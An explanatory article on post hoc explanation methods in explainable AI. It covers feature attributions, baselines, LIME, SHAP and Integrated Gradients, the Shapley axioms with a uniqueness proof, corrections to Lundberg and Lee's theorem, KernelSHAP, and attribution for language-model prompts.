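# What makes a post hoc explanation method good: efficiency, symmetry, robustness and human comprehensibility

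## What is a post hoc explanation, and by what criteria is it judged?

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output. It is made after training ("post hoc" is Latin for "after this") and does not change the model. Accurate models such as deep neural networks can have millions of learned parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one patient got a high risk score or one applicant was denied a loan. The field that develops and tests post hoc explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

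The model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of features, and returns a number f(x). For a classifier, this number is usually the score or probability of one class. The explanation has to answer the question "why this output for this x?" It can take many forms, including if-then rules, typical examples and plain text. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Feature importance scores were the most common form, and most of the methods explained single predictions rather than the whole model. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

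### A loan application

Suppose a lender's model computes a credit score as

f = 30 + 0.6 × income − 0.5 × debt + 2 × years in the current job,

with income and debt in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 55. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 30 and six years in the job scores 51, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and four years in the job, and scores 58. A feature attribution can divide the gap of −7 among the three features. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a simple rule: multiply each weight by the distance between the applicant's value and the average. Income then gets −6, debt −5 and years in the job +4, which add up to −7. (Nobody needs a post hoc explanation for a model this simple, since the weights are there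 to read. Its use here is that anyone can check the scores by hand.)

In this calculation, the average applicant is the baseline, the input with which the explained input is compared. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the use of a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the cause absent and ask what would have changed. The baseline is a concrete input that represents this absence. For an image classifier it is often an all-black image, and for other models it may be a row of zeros, the population mean or a sample from the training data.

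The explanation changes a good deal when we compare the same applicant with a typical successful one, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10, eight years in the job and a score of 65. Income, which was the largest item against the applicant, now gets 0. Debt gets −10, and years in the job, which was positive before, gets −4. Both sets of scores are correct, because they compare the applicant with different reference points.

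Many methods also need to know what the model would return if only some of the features were known. A model cannot usually run on half an application form, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the rest. The rule for doing so is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of known features. Write R for the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common choices:

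- Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). The remaining features take their values from one baseline x′.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_R)]. The remaining features come from a reference distribution, drawn without regard to the known ones, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only those inputs that share the known values.

Suppose only the applicant's income, 40, is known. The interventional rule fills in the average debt of 20 and the average four years, which gives 52. If people who earn 40 owe 15 on average, the conditional rule uses that debt instead and gives 54.5. The two rules are guaranteed to agree when the features are independent, but features in lending data seldom are.

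### How four methods produce their scores

The oldest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Practitioners often multiply this rate by the feature's value, by analogy with the terms of a linear model. The loan model's gradients are 0.6, −0.5 and 2 for every applicant, and the products for this applicant are 24, −15 and 12.

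*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which needs no access to the inside of the model f. LIME splits the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches, then switches off random selections of them and runs f on each altered copy. It fits a linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting how many pieces may have a non-zero coefficient, and uses the coefficients as the pieces' scores. LIME looks for the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f near the input, π sets what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. The method therefore includes two criteria for a good explanation, accuracy about the model (L) and ease of reading (Ω).

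SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's family of explanation methods. It starts from the model's expected output when no feature is known, reveals the features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expectation. These amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The average for each feature is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Lundberg and Lee define the expectation as conditional on the revealed features, but often approximate it by assuming the features are independent. They also show that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights.

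Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network.

With the average applicant as baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (assuming independent features) both give −6 for income, −5 for debt and +4 for time in the job on the loan model. Multiplying the gradient by the value gives 24, −15 and 12. So income counts against the applicant under the first two methods but strongly in the applicant's favour under the third. The difference again comes from the baseline, because multiplying by the raw value in effect compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in the job.

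When features interact, the baseline also determines which features get credit for the interaction. Sarpong and Commey consider the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 with a baseline of (1, 0).

### Why explanations need criteria at all

We can check a loan model's predictions against records of who repaid. We usually can't check an explanation this way, because we would already need to know how the model reached its output. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that the available measures for feature attribution mostly show how a method compares with its competitors and provide little information about its absolute quality.

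Checking whether an explanation looks sensible does not establish whether it describes the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words with the highest scores in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". From the scores alone, a reader could not have told whether LIME or the classifier had gone wrong. The training data showed that the classifier was at fault and that LIME had described it correctly. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

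Researchers worry more about the reverse case, in which an explanation looks reasonable but the model works in some other way, because it can build trust in a model that may not deserve it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) consider the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation, and find that a person who relies on plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. Even so, Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing a method offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, and that one in five tested the method on users.

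The correct explanation is usually unknown, but researchers can construct a setting where it is known in advance and compare a method's scores with it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for single predictions on tabular data and extends the approach to time series. Such tests can catch a method that fails on an easy case, but passing one is weaker evidence about how well the method explains a model trained on real loans.

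### Axioms, measurements and people

In the ordinary case, according to *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), researchers usually list the properties a good explanation should have and check for them. They do this in three quite different ways.

Some criteria are axioms, and a mathematician can prove whether a method satisfies them. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus the baseline output, as −6, −5 and +4 add up to −7. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that contribute identically, and dummy requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the value. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors from the altered inputs, the model and the attribution method. A proof avoids that problem and holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't determine which baseline or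 value function to use. Both sets of loan scores above satisfy efficiency, yet they give income different scores.

Other criteria are properties that a computer can measure by running the model and the explanation method many times. The two best known are faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model) and robustness (how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly). Measuring them is inexpensive and needs no participants, but the resulting number may not capture the property. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) insist on distinguishing the property (a quality such as faithfulness) from the metric (a formula meant to capture it), since several metrics can target one property and rank methods differently. Their worked example is a popular faithfulness metric that masks the highest-scoring pixels and records how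 far the model's confidence falls. A method could do well on this metric by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, whether or not the model relied on them.

Finally, researchers can observe what people do with an explanation. Nauta and colleagues adopt Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's division between studies with domain experts on a real task and studies with lay people on a simplified one. Evaluations without people rely on computed proxies instead. Dembinsky and colleagues regard human studies as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people. But these studies are poorly suited to measuring faithfulness, because participants cannot see inside the model. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues also argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people already expected.

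A method can therefore do well on one kind of criterion and badly on another. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand the prediction from the feature weights. Those weights might still satisfy every axiom above.

### The published lists of properties

In 2018 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec listed properties for judging explanation methods and the explanations they produce. Christoph Molnar sets out the list in *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of his online textbook. Four properties describe the method: the kind of explanation it can express, how much it relies on the model's inner workings, how many types of model it works on, and how much computation it needs. Nine describe the individual explanation: accuracy on unseen data, fidelity to the model, consistency,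 stability, comprehensibility, certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness. Molnar calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room" and says it is hard to define or measure but extremely important to get right.

Nauta and colleagues identified twelve properties, which they named the Co-12. Six concern content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity), three concern presentation (compactness, composition, confidence) and three concern the user (context, coherence, controllability). They left out computing cost because they judged that it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the mathematical definitions behind such terms and reduced them to four properties: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity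 is the degree to which explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for instance equally faithful for men and women.

| What the property concerns | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | Fidelity | Correctness | Faithfulness |
| Effect of small changes in the input | Stability | Continuity | Robustness |
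| Effort of reading | Comprehensibility | Compactness, composition, covariate complexity | Complexity |
| Same explanation for models that behave alike | Consistency | Consistency | No separate entry |
| Statement of certainty | Certainty | Confidence | Left to work on uncertainty |
| Fit with prior beliefs | No entry | Coherence | Rejected as a property |
| Needs and control of the user | No entry | Context, controllability | Left to user studies |
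| Equal quality across groups | No entry | No entry | Homogeneity |

Subhash and colleagues list four properties rather than twelve partly because they admit only those that a formula can describe. They hold that only user studies can truly measure the human-centred ones. The lists differ most over whether an explanation should fit prior beliefs. Subhash and colleagues reject this criterion because a faithful explanation of a bad model ought to look implausible, as LIME's did for the newsgroup classifier. Nauta and colleagues keep it, as coherence, but warn against confusing it with correctness. The two positions are close in practice, since neither treats plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

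None of the three lists has a separate heading for the game-theoretic axioms. Subhash and colleagues treat the requirement that scores add up as part of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues include a different axiom under consistency: two models with identical outputs should get identical explanations. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* does have a separate category for axiomatic criteria, alongside faithfulness and complexity.

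### One property with many names, one name for many properties

The table shows three names for robustness, and Subhash and colleagues report that some authors even call it fidelity. Efficiency has even more names. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. It is called summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input backwards through a neural network. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) adds that game theorists call local accuracy "additivity", but in the usual statement of Shapley's axioms, additivity means that the scores for a sum of two games must equal the sums of the scores for each.

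The opposite confusion does more damage, because two papers can then seem to report on the same thing. "Sensitivity" is the plainest case:

- For Sundararajan and colleagues it is an axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. A good method has this property.
- For Subhash and colleagues it is the opposite of robustness: how much the explanation changes when the input does. Less is usually better.
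- "Sensitivity-n", which they classify as a test of faithfulness, requires that for any n features the scores add up to the change in output when those features go back to the baseline.
- In *Bridging the Gap in XAI* it is another name for randomisation tests, which examine how explanations respond to changes in the input data or the model's parameters.

In a paper, "high sensitivity" may therefore be praise or criticism of a method. Even in work on robustness, high sensitivity is sometimes desirable. Subhash and colleagues note that replacing the model's learned weights with random ones should change an explanation a great deal, since otherwise the explanation cannot depend on what the model learned.

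"Completeness" also has several meanings. If it means efficiency, the loan scores of −6, −5 and +4 are complete. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, with a full description of the model's internal workings at one extreme. By that standard the three scores are far from complete, since they do not include the weights and would not let the applicant work out the result of paying off half the debt. In a third sense, an explanation built from high-level concepts is complete if the concepts alone are enough to make predictions about as accurate as the original model's.

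The confusion persists despite several attempts to clear it up. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found identical metric names with different definitions, and different names for the same property. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) starts from the Co-12 but notes that there is no consensus in the literature on which properties matter most. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new metric come with a one-page card stating the property it targets, its assumptions and its known failures. They concede that the card would not settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

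## Why do efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity lead to the Shapley value?

The names of the game-theoretic axioms cause less confusion, because each axiom is a formula. The axioms go back to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what several players earn together. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the earnings meets a few modest requirements. The proof also applies to explanations if we treat the features as the players and the model's output as their earnings.

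A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every group of players S, called a coalition. For a model, the players are the features, and the value function v(S) is the output we assume when we know only the features in S. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins S. An attribution rule φ gives each player i in a game a score φᵢ(v).

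### The axioms and the formula

In symbols, the four axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Such features are interchangeable, and their names or their position in the data must make no difference.
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. Whether a feature that the model never uses meets this condition can depend on the value function.
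- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games with the same players. If a model adds up the outputs of two smaller models, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

Shapley's own list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, has three axioms because one covers both efficiency and dummy. Textbooks also differ in how they use the word "dummy". Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call the axiom above "null" and use "dummy" for a stronger one, under which a player who always adds the same amount must receive exactly that amount.

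The Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The fraction makes sense if we imagine the players arriving one by one in random order. As Sarpong and Commey note, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore gives a player's expected marginal contribution on arrival.

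The model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ also has an input x₃ that it never uses. To explain its output at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0, 0), we set the features outside each coalition to zero, which gives v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 3 and v({1, 2}) = 9. Adding x₃ to any coalition changes nothing. If x₁ is added before x₂, x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 7. If x₂ is added before x₁, x₂ adds 3 and x₁ adds 6. Each case covers half of the six possible orders, so x₁ scores (2 + 6)/2 = 4, x₂ scores (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and x₃ scores 0.

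The scores sum to 9, which is the output minus the baseline output (efficiency), and the unused x₃ gets 0 (dummy). We can see the other two axioms by splitting the model into its terms. In 4x₁x₂, neither feature changes the term's value without the other, so they get 2 each (symmetry). The term 2x₁ gives x₁ another 2, the term 3x₂ gives x₂ another 3, and each feature's score for the whole model is the sum of its scores for the terms (additivity).

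### Why no other scores satisfy all four

The proof also works by splitting a game into terms. Gevaert and Saeys present a version based on a 1975 paper by Pradeep Dubey.

1. Break the game up. The unanimity game u_T is worth 1 if a coalition includes every member of T and 0 otherwise, as in a committee where each member of T has a veto. There are 2ⁿ − 1 of these games, one for each non-empty coalition, and they are linearly independent. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is therefore a sum of multiples of them, v = Σ a_T u_T, in exactly one way. (For a model, we subtract the baseline output first.) To find the coefficients, start with single players and work upwards: a_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all smaller coalitions inside T. In the example, the coefficients are 2 for {1}, 3 for {2} and 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 for {1, 2}, and the rest are zero.

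2. Score each piece. In the game a·u_T, players outside T never change the value, so by dummy they score 0. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. By efficiency the scores sum to a. Each member of T must therefore get a/|T|.

3. Add up. By additivity, φᵢ(v) is the sum of a_T/|T| over all coalitions T that contain i.

None of the steps leaves a choice, so at most one rule satisfies the four axioms. The Shapley value averages each player's marginal contributions over all orders of arrival. In any one order, the players' marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A dummy adds nothing, no matter when it arrives. If players i and j are interchangeable, swapping them in any order gives an order in which j adds what i added before. Each marginal contribution in v +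 w is the sum of the contributions in v and in w. The averages therefore satisfy all four axioms.

In step 1, a_T measures what the features in T produce together beyond what smaller groups of them produce. The theorem thus shows that the axioms require dividing each interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

### Young's route through monotonicity

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify intuitively for explanations, since someone who asks why one loan was refused is not adding games together. Peyton Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982), a working paper that led to a journal article in 1985, derives the Shapley value without additivity. It keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces dummy and additivity with strong monotonicity, which requires that φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least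 as large in game v as in game w.

Applied in both directions, the condition implies that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games has the same score in both. Dummy follows because a player who never adds anything has the same marginal contributions as in the game where every coalition has value 0. Symmetry and efficiency give every player a score of 0 in that game.

The example illustrates the rest of the proof. Deleting the term 3x₂ does not affect what x₁ adds to any coalition, so x₁ must score the same in 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ as in the full model. In that smaller game, x₂ adds what it adds in 4x₁x₂ alone, so it must score 2 in both, by symmetry and efficiency. The total is 6 and x₃ gets 0, which leaves 4 for x₁. The same reasoning gives x₂ a score of 5 in the full model.

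In general, the proof is an induction on the number of unanimity terms. A player who is missing from some term has the same score as in a game with fewer terms. Players who belong to every term are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever efficiency leaves over. (Young's own induction is slightly more complicated, because the paper deals only with games in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces.)

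The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, and it also satisfies additivity. Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore reject at least one of the other three properties.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem, and the axiom it left out

Lundberg and Lee brought Young's result into machine learning. They treat an explanation as a small model, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and they require it to have three properties. The first, local accuracy, is efficiency. The second, consistency, is strong monotonicity, which means that if the model being explained changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall. The third, missingness, gives a score of 0 to any feature that is absent from the input being explained,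 such as a blank field on a form. Missingness resembles dummy but is weaker, because it does not cover a feature that is present but makes no difference.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Young also assumed symmetry in his proof, but they claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting because consistency implied it. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

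*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) disproves the claim with a counterexample that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by how much it changes the output. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature ⅓. The fixed-order scores still sum to the output. They are also consistent, because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions and so cannot fall if none of those contributions falls.

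*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) repeated the claim after the counterexample had appeared, deriving the Shapley value from efficiency, monotonicity and missingness (there in the form of dummy) and listing symmetry as an extra property. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a full treatment. It uses a game with two features worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The features are interchangeable, but a fixed-order rule gives them 2 and 1 and still satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. The thesis also traces the error to a step in the original proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

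Van Batenburg found two more faults, both involving absent features. First, Lundberg and Lee's printed formula has the wrong weights, and in one small example its scores sum to 1 when they should sum to 2. Second, no method can satisfy symmetry, local accuracy and missingness together if symmetry also applies to absent features, because an absent feature can be interchangeable with a present one but must still score 0. The corrected theorem applies symmetry and consistency only to present features and uses the standard Shapley weights for them.

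The argument that SHAP's rivals must violate local accuracy or consistency fails, because some of them violate only symmetry, which a user may have reason to allow. This doesn't undermine SHAP as a method, since the Shapley value is symmetric anyway.

### KernelSHAP: the same scores from a regression

The Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition, and with 30 features there are more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem offers a way to economise. The Shapley values are the coefficients φ that minimise

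Σ π(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions and the weight of a coalition with s of the n features is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)].

Here C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This is LIME's regression with the complexity penalty set to zero and a particular set of weights. LIME's own weights are heuristic, and the coefficients they produce are not in general Shapley values.

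The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must be exact for both. φ₀ therefore equals v(∅), and the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest have the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 1/10, and a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700.

To prove the theorem, van Batenburg first uses the two exact constraints to eliminate two unknowns, which leaves an ordinary weighted regression with a single minimum. Solving it and collecting terms gives the coefficient of each v(S) in φᵢ, which is 1/[s × C(n, s)] if S contains i and −1/[(s + 1) × C(n, s + 1)] if it does not. These are the weights in the Shapley formula.

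The regression does not have to fit well for this to work. In the running example, all coalitions of one or two features have the same weight, and the best fit has the coefficients 4, 5 and 0. It predicts 4 for x₁ alone, where the true value is 2. The explanation model g reproduces the output for the full input but can be far off when only some of the features are present.

In practice, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee report that this needs fewer runs of the model than sampling the Shapley formula directly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the main part of the error in such estimators depends on two things: how the method samples coalitions, and what simple function it uses, openly or implicitly, to approximate v. ("Efficiency" in their title means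 statistical precision.)

Sampling methods differ in which axioms they keep. Averaging over a random sample of orders keeps efficiency and dummy exactly, because both hold within every order. Symmetry holds only on average, and with a single sampled order the method is the same as the fixed-order rule. Sampled KernelSHAP keeps efficiency because it is built in as a constraint, but the method can give interchangeable features different scores and a dummy a nonzero score. Deep SHAP, a faster variant for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, this breaks the guarantees, because the scores depend on how the network's parameters are arranged as well as on the function it computes.

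### What each axiom rules out

For each of the four axioms, some rule violates it but satisfies the other three. The table shows the scores for the running example and for a product of three features, both at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline.

| Axiom given up | Rule | 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 4, 5, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Efficiency | Leave-one-out: v(N) − v(N without i) | 6, 7, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
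| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 4, 5, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Symmetry | One fixed order | 2, 7, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dummy | Equal split among all features | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Additivity | Equal split among features that are not dummies | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players with equal weight. In the product x₁x₂x₃, a feature makes a difference only when both of the others are present, which is one coalition in four, so each feature gets ¼ and the scores sum to ¾. The Shapley value gives that coalition a weight of ⅓, because each feature arrives last in a third of all orders. The two values agree for models whose interactions involve at most two features, such as the running example.

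Gevaert and Saeys place both in a larger family. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the coalition. A random-order value averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, which can have any probabilities. Random-order values always satisfy efficiency but need not satisfy symmetry. If x₁ precedes x₂ with probability ¾ in the running example, the scores are 3, 6 and 0. The Shapley value is the only rule that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

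### Are these reasonable demands on an explanation?

Efficiency gives the scores a unit, so an applicant who reads −6, −5 and +4 knows that these are credit points and that they add up to the whole gap of −7. The applicant could not read leave-one-out scores this way. In the running example, they sum to 13 when the gap is 9, because both features get full credit for the interaction.

But scores that add up depend on how someone divides the input into features. Suppose an engineer merges x₂ and x₃ in the product x₁x₂x₃ into one column. The model's output stays the same, but x₁'s Shapley value rises from ⅓ to ½, and the combined share of x₂ and x₃ falls from ⅔ to ½. The Banzhaf value gives x₂ and x₃ ¼ each before the merger and gives the merged column their sum, ½. Gevaert and Saeys call this property 2-efficiency, and the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that has it. No semivalue therefore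 has both efficiency and 2-efficiency. For pixels or word fragments, where the division into features is fairly arbitrary, 2-efficiency may well matter more.

Efficiency and symmetry together can also produce an explanation that gives every player 0. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which any one or two of three players are worth 1, while all three together are worth 0. The paper uses this game to show that the Banzhaf value can give everyone 0 even when the players matter. The Shapley value does the same, since three interchangeable players must split a total of 0 equally.

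Without symmetry, the order of columns in a spreadsheet could decide the scores. Two features of a trained model are seldom exactly interchangeable, so the axiom rarely applies directly to a whole model. It takes effect in step 2 of the proof, where it splits every interaction equally, and people who know something about the features may not want an equal split. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also review, divides credit first between groups of features and then within each group. If x₁ and x₂ come from one sensor and x₃ from another, the three features receive ¼, ¼ and ½ of the credit for the product x₁x₂x₃. The Owen value keeps efficiency and dummy but gives up symmetry, as do the methods in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which use causal knowledge about the features.

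Dummy is the hardest axiom to object to, since few people would want an explanation to credit a feature that never makes a difference. The axiom requires a dummy to score 0, but features that do make a difference can also score 0, as in the game with the blank explanation.

The best practical argument for additivity is that when a model averages many smaller ones, as a random forest does, its scores are the averages of the smaller models' scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) accepts that additivity suits additive models, where dropping it could give every relevant feature the same score, but finds the Shapley value uninformative for other models. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature scores f(x)/d, so a feature at 10 and a feature at 0.1 get equal credit.

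The example is good, but it is not an objection to additivity in particular, because symmetry and efficiency are enough to produce f(x)/d here. Every coalition except the full one has an expected output of zero, so the game is a multiple of a single unanimity game. Someone who dislikes that answer has to change one of those two axioms or the value function.

The axioms single out the Shapley value even when only one model is involved. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that they need to hold only for the game in question, its subgames (the same game with some players left out) and the sums and differences of these. So it doesn't help much to object that nobody adds up different models when explaining one.

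### When the model is a language model

A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers and v(S) is no longer a fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined what this does to the axioms. Their features are parts of a prompt. To find the value of a coalition, they send the model only those parts and measure how similar its answer is to the answer for the full prompt. They compared four ways of computing scores:

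| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with a new answer for every evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, with one stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of neighbouring features | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails in the top row because the proof needs each intermediate v(S) to cancel, appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Two random answers to the same prompt can have different values, so these terms may not cancel. Averaging several answers reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

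The "yes" for symmetry and dummy in that row is conditional, as Naudot and colleagues state explicitly. For dummy, the guarantee is that a feature scores 0 if the measured values with and without it are equal for every coalition. With random answers, these values will often differ even for a feature that has no influence on the model. When they differ, the guarantee does not apply, and the feature can easily get a small positive or negative score.

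Storing one answer per coalition restores all three axioms, because v is then an ordinary game. But that game is built from one set of random answers, so another run could produce a different game and different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is.

The sliding window saves time by varying only a few neighbouring features at once and keeping all the others in the prompt. It then averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. On the running example, with a window of two features, it gives 4, 6 and 0, which sum to 10 instead of 9. The middle feature belongs to both windows, and in one of them x₁ is always present, so x₂ gets the whole interaction there. For the product x₁x₂ alone, the scores are ½, ¾ and 0, although x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable. (The counterexample printed in *llmSHAP* leaves out the features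 outside the window, which the algorithm keeps, but the verdict in the table is right.)

With ten features, the Shapley value needs 10,240 calls to the model if every evaluation gets a new answer and 1,024 if answers are stored, while a window of three needs only 64. In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, then compared each method's scores with those of the Shapley value with new answers. The version with stored answers agreed with it most steadily across prompts of different lengths, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three came in between. Because the reference scores are themselves based on random answers and come from the method that fails efficiency, the experiment measures how far the methods agree with one another and can't show which describes the model best.

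## What do the axioms for gradient-based methods require?

In Shapley's axioms, a feature is either present or absent. The inputs of a neural network usually vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore stated their axioms for the model f itself, given an input x and a baseline x′:

- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ in only one feature and f(x) ≠ f(x′), that feature gets a non-zero score.
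- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which f does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g.
- Efficiency: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping features i and j never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.

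Sensitivity (b) is the dummy axiom, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums. Symmetry preservation is weaker than Shapley's symmetry because it applies only when the symmetric features have equal values.

### Why the plain gradient fails

The gradient can violate sensitivity (a) even in a network with a single rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Changing the only feature from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, so sensitivity (a) requires the feature to have a non-zero score. But the gradient at 2 is zero, and multiplying it by the feature's value still gives zero.

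Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this problem saturation and show that it can also affect methods that remove features one at a time. Their example amounts to min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out and the gradient both give each feature a score of 0. Gradient-based scores can also jump when the output hardly changes. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it.

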